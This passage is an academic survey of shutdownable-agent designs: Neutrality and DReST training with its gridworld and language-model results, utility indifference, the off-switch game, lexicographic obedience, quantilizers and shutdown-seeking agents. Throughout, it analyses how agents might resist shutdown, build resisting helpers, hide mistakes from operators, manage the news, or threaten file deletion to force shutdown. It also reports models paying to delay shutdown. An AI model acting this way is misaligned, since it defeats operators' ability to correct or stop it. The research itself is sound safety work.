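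Another exception arises when escaping shutdown would be evidence of the agent's abilities. Suppose the agent expects to make 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one if it allows shutdown. If it resists, it expects to make 0 and 10, since an agent that can defeat its operators can probably also make a lot of paperclips. Neither option is better for both lengths, so Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting. Thornley replies that escaping shutdown with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of ability, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting and would probably fail. Relying on this seems risky. His more practical suggestion is to train agents to dislike resisting, which would help even if the aversion were weak and patchy.

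The agent might also create helper agents that resist shutdown. Thornley concedes that POST alone doesn't prevent this, because an agent will create helpers if doing so seems worthwhile for every run length. He points out that the easiest agents to create are exact copies, which would be neutral too. To train a different kind of agent, the original would have to solve an alignment problem of its own. It also wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice. But an agent with internet access may be able to hire another company's model, which isn't a copy and doesn't need to be trained.

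### Neutrality+

Neutrality doesn't determine how an agent should weigh a gain in short runs against a loss in long ones. Suppose an agent can either earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Earning $1 now is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long.

To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when all the runs have the same length. This gives a separate utility function for each length, and developers still have to put these functions on a common scale. To make a dollar count equally in short and long runs, they could train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries that each give an even chance of a short or a long run. One lottery pays $1 if the run is short, and the other pays $1 if it is long.

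Thornley derives a condition called Neutrality+ from Neutrality, this common scale, transitivity and a weak form of independence. Let Xₗ be what lottery X gives if the run has length l, and let uₗ be the utility function for that length. If X and Y give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths, the agent always chooses X over Y when

Σₗ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σₗ uₗ(Yₗ).

Investing gives $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one, for a sum of 3. Earning the dollar now gives $1 in either case, for a sum of 2, so the agent invests. The proof connects these two options through a chain of others:

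- By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to an even chance of $0 in a short run or $2.60 in a long one.
- By the common scale, it is indifferent between that lottery and one that moves $1.20 from the long run to the short one, which gives $1.20 or $1.40.
- By Neutrality again, it prefers this last lottery to $1 in either case.
- By transitivity, it prefers investing to earning the dollar now.

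An ordinary expected-utility maximizer would multiply each term in the sums by the probability of that length given its choice. Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out. In the legal case, the sums are 3 + 9 = 12 and 1 + 7 = 8, however the script changes the chances of shutdown. Developers can give some lengths more weight than others by adjusting the common scale, but the agent's actions never change these weights. Thornley compares such an agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do affects their chance of dying at any moment. This person would still save for the future but wouldn't pay to live longer. The agent doesn't need any false beliefs, because it can know that it could delay its shutdown and still ignore this when making decisions.

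In deployment, an agent of this kind can look like a maximizer again, but the quantity it appears to maximize doesn't depend on the chance of shutdown. The sums rank any two lotteries with the same possible lengths. If Thornley is right that real agents choose only between such lotteries, then the agent's preferences over its actual options are complete. The gaps in its preferences appear only in training, when developers make it choose between runs of definite length.

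The agent isn't an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, however, because it also violates independence. Suppose it will soon learn the result of a coin toss:

- If the coin lands heads, it will have a long run and earn $2.
- If the coin lands tails, it has an 80% chance of a short run that earns $2 and a 20% chance of a long run that earns $5.

Long runs earn an average of (0.5 · 2 + 0.1 · 5)/0.6 = $2.50 across both results of the coin toss. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, which raises the chance of a long run after tails to 80%. Long runs then earn an average of (0.5 · 2 + 0.4 · 5)/0.9 = $3.33, and short runs still earn $2. The agent therefore builds the robot if doing so is free, and under Neutrality+ it would pay up to about 42 cents for it. If the agent can act only after seeing tails, it won't pay even one cent to resist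 shutdown.

Soares and colleagues called a similar problem "managing the news". Thornley expects it to be rare, because an agent needs resources to bind itself in advance, and the way that uses the fewest resources will probably be visible to people. He also admits that the money-pump arguments for independence could give such agents a reason to change their own preferences. A designer who gives up completeness in this way therefore has to give up independence as well.

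### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that prefer some run lengths to others. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, some deterministic policy earns the highest possible reward, and training may well find one. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward that favors random choice.

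The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series. Its reward in the i-th run is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where c is its score, m is the highest score possible in a run of that length, k is the number of lengths available, and N is how often it has already chosen this length in the series. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The fraction (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up by now if the agent had chosen them all equally often.

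Suppose runs can have two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent's first two runs were both long. If the agent scores perfectly in the third run, it earns 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9 if that run is long and 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11 if it is short.

The agent must not be able to observe or remember its earlier choices. Otherwise, it could alternate between short and long runs and earn a high reward without choosing randomly. An agent that can't tell the runs apart has to choose the long run with the same probability q every time. In a series of two runs, it chooses the same length twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is lowest when q is ½. Thornley and colleagues proved that in any series of more than one run, a policy that maximizes the expected DReST reward chooses all lengths equally often and gets the best possible score for each. Such an agent draws a length at random and then does as well as it can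 in a run of that length, much as random dictatorship draws a voter at random and then chooses that voter's favorite.

### Experiments in gridworlds

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. By default a run ends after four steps, but an agent that reaches a certain square gets four more. In the main example, the best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

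Each agent was scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of choosing each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the agent's score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose. Ten agents trained with DReST averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ten agents trained with an ordinary reward averaged 0.20 for neutrality, because they nearly always extended their runs, and 0.94 for usefulness.

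In complicated tasks, developers may not know the best possible score m for each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore also tried leaving m out of the formula. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin for one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin for the other.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in unfamiliar grids. Agents trained with DReST scored 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C) on neutrality, while those trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. DReST also made the agents 11% (PPO) and 17% (A2C) more useful in these grids, although the ordinary agents had been more useful in the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing randomly kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

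### Experiments on language models

On October 7, 2026, Cullen and colleagues corrected their results for language models because the order of the options had partly caused some of the earlier results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

They fine-tuned four models with DReST on 2,048 prompts, most of which offered a better and a worse piece of work at each of two shutdown times. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model with an ordinary reward based on the score. On 500 prompts about new kinds of tasks, the DReST models had neutrality scores from 0.65 to 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less for the ordinary-reward models. With eight answers per prompt, even a perfectly random chooser would average only about 0.90. The DReST models' usefulness scores were at least 0.99, so they almost always picked the better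 work for the shutdown time they chose.

The models then had to choose between lotteries, as in the legal case. Cullen and colleagues also wrote 300 prompts in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The percentages of answers that paid to delay shutdown were:

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary reward | Small gain, DReST |
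|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

Compared with the ordinary reward, DReST reduced the share of answers in which models gave something up to delay shutdown. The share fell by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 17 to 27 points when the gain was small. But it was still 66% to 93% on the main test, and a neutral agent would never make that choice.

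Control prompts tested whether the models still chose sensibly in other cases. When influencing shutdown improved the work for at least one run length and made it no worse for the other, DReST models influenced it in 95% to 100% of answers. When influencing shutdown lowered both the expected score and the score for each length, they did so in 3% to 8% of answers. They almost never gave anything up for an earlier shutdown.

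Two results count against the explanation that DReST just made all the models' choices more random. First, randomness would push the shares toward 50%, but two models fell below 50% in the test with small gains. Second, when Cullen and colleagues made the original Qwen model's answers more random without DReST, how often it influenced shutdown changed by at most about two percentage points before many answers became unreadable. They acknowledge that no setting made the model choose as randomly as DReST did, so this second comparison isn't conclusive.

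The results support a weaker claim than Thornley's argument needs. DReST training carried over only partly from choices between runs to choices between lotteries, and more random models weren't more neutral in Thornley's sense. The most random model, gpt-oss-20b, paid to delay shutdown in 75% of answers, while the least random, Granite, did so in 66%. Agents may therefore need separate training to satisfy the premise that they won't pay to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference between. The questions were also hypothetical and stated the odds, so the answers don't show what the models would do if they could actually influence their shutdown.

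### Lost performance

Thorstad objects that making agents safe in this way reduces their performance too much. He compares a neutral agent to a person who decides not to pay their taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they will prefer to have kept the money. The person ignores that paying makes jail less likely. An agent trained with DReST similarly does its best for each run length but ignores the benefits of a longer run.

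Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 1,000 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time, it collects 500.5 coins on average, 499.5 fewer than if it always chose the long run, although its usefulness score is perfect. Thorstad points out that we can make this loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long run.

Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. You would be wrong to refuse on the grounds that you would rather have the $10 whether or not someone smashes the windshield, because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windshield. A neutral agent has no such preference between long and short runs, so it doesn't make this mistake. But its user may well prefer the longer run, just as the car's owner prefers the intact windshield.

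The loss can be even greater in deployment, as another of Thornley's examples shows. An agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is not shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing only $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early.

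Thornley accepts this as a drawback. He replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about breaking the law, which they couldn't do if it resisted. That addresses theft, but an agent might also frustrate its operators in legal ways, such as by using up its computing budget too fast. Developers would have to find and penalize each of these behaviors.

Thornley defends the design's usefulness by noting that POST allows nearly any preferences between runs of the same length, and that neutral agents can invest for the long term. They can also protect themselves from damage. A robot will wait for traffic to pass rather than risk being hit by a car, because only a shutdown signal counts as ending a run, and a broken robot that hasn't received one is still in the same run. Operators can also provide long runs without any effort from the agent. The design should therefore reduce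 an agent's usefulness most in jobs where the agent's conduct largely determines how long people let it continue.

Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, which Thorstad thinks people have overestimated. It also depends on how large the drawback is in realistic work. Cullen and colleagues haven't measured that yet, but they plan to train neutral agents and test how well these agents pursue goals when longer runs count in their favor.

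## Other designs and the conditions they give up

Thornley's agents avoid the shutdown theorems because they have no preference about when they shut down. Other designers have kept completeness and given up a different condition. The oldest of these proposals compensates the agent for being shut down.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system if it turns against people. A clever system would first take control of the detonator. Armstrong suggests letting a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, set off the explosives with very high probability, and making the system value both results of the event equally. If the system then turns against people, it will probably leave the detonator alone, because its plan is easier without that step.

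Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. The programmers supply two utility functions, N for normal operation and S for shutting down properly. If the agent's first action is a, its utility is N if nobody then presses the button and S + f(a) if someone does, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the utility it could have expected if the button had not been pressed. The second cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. So whatever its first action, the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed.

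The robot from the earlier example could lower the chance of a press from 40% to 10% by hiding a mistake. Finishing its work is worth 10, or 9 if it hides the mistake. Suppose S gives 2 for shutting down. If the robot hides nothing, f is 8, so it expects 10 with or without a press. If it hides the mistake, f is 7, so it expects 9. It therefore hides nothing. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any expected utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. The agent also shuts down after a press, because it can no longer do anything to change f.

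This design gives up Option Set Independence, because how the robot ranks shutting down depends on what else is available. The robot is indifferent between shutting down and finishing work worth 10. If continuing becomes worth 1,000, it is still indifferent between continuing and shutting down. An agent with fixed, transitive preferences would then have to be indifferent between 10 and 1,000.

Soares and colleagues found two serious failures. Before a press, the agent acts exactly like one that is certain nobody will press the button, so it doesn't prepare for a press. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a feature that stops the machines when someone presses the button would take a little time and reduce N from 10 to 9.99. Without the feature, a press leaves the machines running, which scores −1,000 under S. But f then rises to 1,010, so the agent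 still expects 10 after a press. It would expect only 9.99 with the feature, so it leaves the feature out.

The second failure is called "managing the news". Suppose a fair coin toss will give the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 without a press. The correction term would also give it 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people will press the button.

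This trick doesn't work on Armstrong's quantum measurement, because the result can't depend on the coin. But people press a button when they see a reason to, and an agent can influence what they see. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version also avoids the failure with the machinery, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and accept bad gambles. Armstrong warns that a self-improving system might keep the correction while changing its other values in ways that defeat the purpose.

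Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that makes an agent shut down when the button is pressed, neither prevent nor cause a press, create only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a construction, applicable to any goal, that is meant to meet all of these requirements, though it needs an extension to cover new agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls building a stably indifferent agent an unsolved problem. It adds that a related result by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, on keeping interruptions from distorting what an agent learns, covers only some algorithms and holds only in the limit.

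### Uncertainty about the objective

An agent might also accept shutdown because it considers the person at the switch better informed. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off.

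Suppose a gardening robot is considering cutting down an old tree. It estimates a 60% chance that cutting it down is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Cutting the tree down without asking has an expected utility of 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 20 = −2, and switching off has a utility of 0. If the robot asks and the owner always decides correctly, the utility is 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, so the expected utility is 0.6 · 10 = 6.

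Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability ε in either case. Asking is then worth

0.6 · (1 − ε) · 10 − 0.4 · ε · 20 = 6 − 14ε.

This is above 0 as long as ε is below 3/7, or about 43%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad, even if it is very confident of one.

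The robot in the off-switch game is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer and can meet all six conditions of Thornley's First Theorem. But the theorem assumes that the agent's action changes only the chance of a press, and the game drops that assumption. When it isn't switched off, the robot can expect +10 if it asked an owner who never errs, but only −2 if it disabled its switch.

The incentive to defer weakens as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the plan is worth +10. Going ahead is now worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so the robot asks only if the owner errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to ask anyone who might err. Sometimes we want this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

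Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the simulations, a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justified produced less value, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable its switch, get the information there, and then decide without the person.

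A more basic problem is that the robot must already be trying to satisfy the person's preferences, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximizes people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist if the programmers tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain only about what its programmers left open, which is how best to satisfy people, and their mistake was making internal satisfaction the goal.

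Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, accepts the goal of satisfying human preferences and argues that deference can fail anyway. One reason is that an agent may not value learning. An agent can prefer to avoid free information because it might be misled, if it gives extra weight to the worst case, lacks precise probabilities, or isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly.

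The other reason is that people send misleading signals. Neth's example is an assistant, Rob, that is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice. Rob considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance that she doesn't, in which case it is worth −5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

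0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob therefore books the hotel without asking Alice if ε is above about 1.2%. It would still be willing to hear her answer if it could then decide for itself. But if ε is 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said, so an agent can value information about our preferences without obeying us.

If Rob's beliefs are accurate, his not deferring does little harm. With ε at 2%, Alice gains about 0.3 on average from it. Neth's main worry is that Rob's initial beliefs may be badly wrong. Uncertainty was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right objective, but they now have to specify the right beliefs about it, which may be just as hard. The stakes are also higher when an agent considers an irreversible action, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

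An operator's ignorance can have the same effect as an operator's error. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For example, a robot that knows why a strange-looking plan is safe may resist because it expects its operator to stop the plan by mistake. This problem is most serious for the most capable agents, which will often know things that their operators don't.

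### Absolute priority for shutdown

A designer who doesn't want obedience to depend on the agent's beliefs can rank it above everything else. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) derive such a ranking from three requirements. A robot should never block a shutdown when told to shut down, it should never shut itself down when told to keep running, and its preferences about tasks should be independent of its preferences about shutdown.

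If there are finitely many tasks, the last requirement implies that the robot's utility is the sum of two numbers, one for whether it shuts down and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the first two requirements can then hold for all tasks only if the number for shutdown depends on what the person has ordered. In effect, the robot gets a bonus for doing as it is told, which must be larger than any difference in task value.

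Choosing the size of the bonus is difficult. Suppose each job is worth 10 and the bonus is 50. A robot told to shut down with four jobs left gives up 40 and obeys. With six jobs left, it would give up 60, so it blocks the shutdown. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of jobs. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 is the same as infinity plus 8, so the robot would no longer prefer a good job to a bad one.

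*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) found a similar threshold in a small simulated world, where a "child" agent gets one reward for itself and another for caring for a "mother" that can interrupt it. The child gets more reward by switching the mother off unless the reward for care is at least about 82% of the child's own reward. The reward for care would therefore have to grow with the child's own.

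Benavoli and colleagues replace the sum with a lexicographic utility. The robot first compares two options by whether they obey an order to shut down, and it considers the tasks only if there is a tie. No number of tasks can then outweigh the order, and the robot still prefers good work to bad.

A robot that puts avoiding any chance of disobedience ahead of completing jobs gives up continuity. Suppose it can obey and complete ten jobs (A), obey and complete none (B), or disobey and complete a hundred (C). It ranks A above B and B above C, so continuity requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any lottery with a chance of C is worse than B because it risks disobedience, and A for certain is better than B, so no lottery is exactly as good as B.

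The paper's title presents three features as requirements of AI safety, but each depends on how Benavoli and colleagues set up the problem:

- Uncertainty is necessary if the robot's only reason to defer is to maximize a person's utility and that person sometimes errs. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that formed a single best estimate from 30 noisy comparisons never deferred. But their own lexicographic robot obeys a shutdown order without being uncertain about anything.
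- The incomplete preferences are the person's. Someone who has to choose between options they can't rank may choose differently each time, which looks like error to the robot and gives it less reason to defer. Letting people answer that they can't compare the options restores the guarantee that the robot defers to a rational person. Without that guarantee, an uncertain robot may still defer in many cases.
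- Lexicographic utility is necessary only if there is no limit to the total value of the tasks. If that value always lies between 0 and 100, a bonus of 101 is enough to make the robot obey whenever it knows the results of its actions.

Benavoli and colleagues respond to the objection that exact updating is intractable by arguing that approximate methods are still better than ignoring uncertainty. That is a good reason to use approximate methods, but they still lack any guarantee that depends on exact updating.

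The finite bonus and the lexicographic ranking differ most when outcomes are uncertain. With a bonus of 101, the robot would accept a 1% chance of disobeying for a gain of more than 1.01 in task value. A lexicographic robot wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-trillion chance for any gain. This can keep it from ever getting to work, because if another hour spent testing its off switch always makes it very slightly more likely to obey, it will keep testing. Soares and colleagues similarly warn about agents that preserve their shutdown behavior "at all costs". Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge the general problem with the example of a robot that strictly follows the rule "do not kill" and so may refuse to drive a car. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the order is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as they do by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

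A designer could tell the robot to treat options as equally obedient if their chances of obedience differ by less than one in a thousand. But the robot's preferences would then form a cycle, because it could accept a series of small reductions in the chance of obedience, each in exchange for one more job, until it reached an option it ranks below the one it started with.

A lexicographic robot may also try to influence which order its operators give. In the model, the robot can't affect which order it gets. If it could, it would score equally well on obedience by obeying an order to stop or an order to continue, so the number of jobs it completes would break the tie. It would complete more jobs if nobody told it to stop, so it would have a reason to hide a failed test from its operators. Thornley's First Theorem doesn't assume continuity, so giving up continuity doesn't by itself avoid the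 theorem.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore ranks other goals besides obedience above the task, which comes last of five. One of the higher goals is to leave the predicted probability of a successful shutdown unchanged. An agent with this goal cares about tampering in its own right, so it violates Thornley's condition of indifference to attempted button manipulation. But almost anything an agent does could change that probability slightly, so the designer again has to decide which changes are too small to count. The paper also shows that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa.

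### Quantilizers

All these designs assume that the agent picks the option it ranks highest. That is risky when its utility function contains mistakes, because the highest-ranked option may be one that the function badly overrates. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer, which chooses at random among fairly good options. It works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as the plans that careful employees would propose.
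2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the distribution, and draw an action from it at random, with the same relative probabilities as before.

Let t(x) be the probability of action x under the trusted distribution. If x is in the best fraction, its new probability is t(x)/q, because the probabilities that remain add up to q and have to be rescaled to add up to 1. (If x falls on the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) Otherwise, its new probability is 0. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(x) is the harm that x does, and harm is never negative, then

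expected harm ≤ Σ (t(x)/q) · h(x) = (1/q) · Σ t(x) · h(x).

The last sum is the expected harm under the trusted distribution, so quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most 1/q.

Suppose one in 100,000 of the employees' plans would disable a safety system and cause $10 million in damage, and the others are harmless. The expected harm from following a random employee's plan is $100. With q at 1%, the worst case is that the harmful plan ranks in the top 1%. The quantilizer then picks it with probability 1 in 1,000, for an expected harm of $10,000. With q at 10%, the worst-case expected harm falls to $1,000, but the plans the quantilizer picks will be less useful on average. If the harmful plan has the highest estimated utility, a maximizer will choose it and cause the full $10 million.

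The bound holds for every measure of harm at once, so developers don't have to define harm or list the ways an agent could interfere with its off switch. If one in a million of the employees' plans would involve tampering with the switch, a quantilizer with q at 1% will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 times.

A quantilizer can have preferences that satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But it gives up the link between preference and choice that Thornley's theorems assume, because it regularly picks one option when it prefers another.

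A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. The distribution's expected harm must be so low that 1/q times as much would still be acceptable, which is hard to confirm when the harm comes from very rare actions. The actions must also be as safe for the agent as they are for people. For example, a million copies of an agent might do damage by all buying the same shares, even though one employee who buys a few does none. If developers train a model to imitate the employees, the bound on harm depends on what the model would do, including any dangerous plans that no employee would propose.

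The distribution must also contain enough good plans. If only one in a million is good enough, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to choose such plans reliably, and the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm. Quantilizers are therefore more suited to improving somewhat on human performance at familiar work than to solving problems that people can't.

Repeated choices also weaken the bound. Suppose an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = ½, and a disaster requires one particular sequence of steps. Each step can double the probability of continuing the sequence, so the disaster can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing complete ten-step plans limits the factor to 2, but the agent can't respond to surprises unless the plan covers them.

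### Agents that want to be shut down

A designer can also accept the First Theorem's conclusion. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, so they will try to get the shutdown button pressed. Operators could get useful work from such an agent by shutting it down when it finishes a task. It has no reason to prolong its run, and if it escaped its restrictions, it would probably switch itself off, which would alert its developers.

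Soares and colleagues identified the danger that an agent that values shutdown too highly may try to make its operators shut it down. Suppose writing a report takes an agent eight hours, while threatening to delete the company's files takes a minute. If either would make the operators press the shutdown button, the agent has a reason to make the threat. The operators could let it press the button itself at any time, but then it would never write the report. They could also announce that they will ignore threats, but the agent would have little reason to believe them, because the button exists so that people can stop an agent that is about to do harm.
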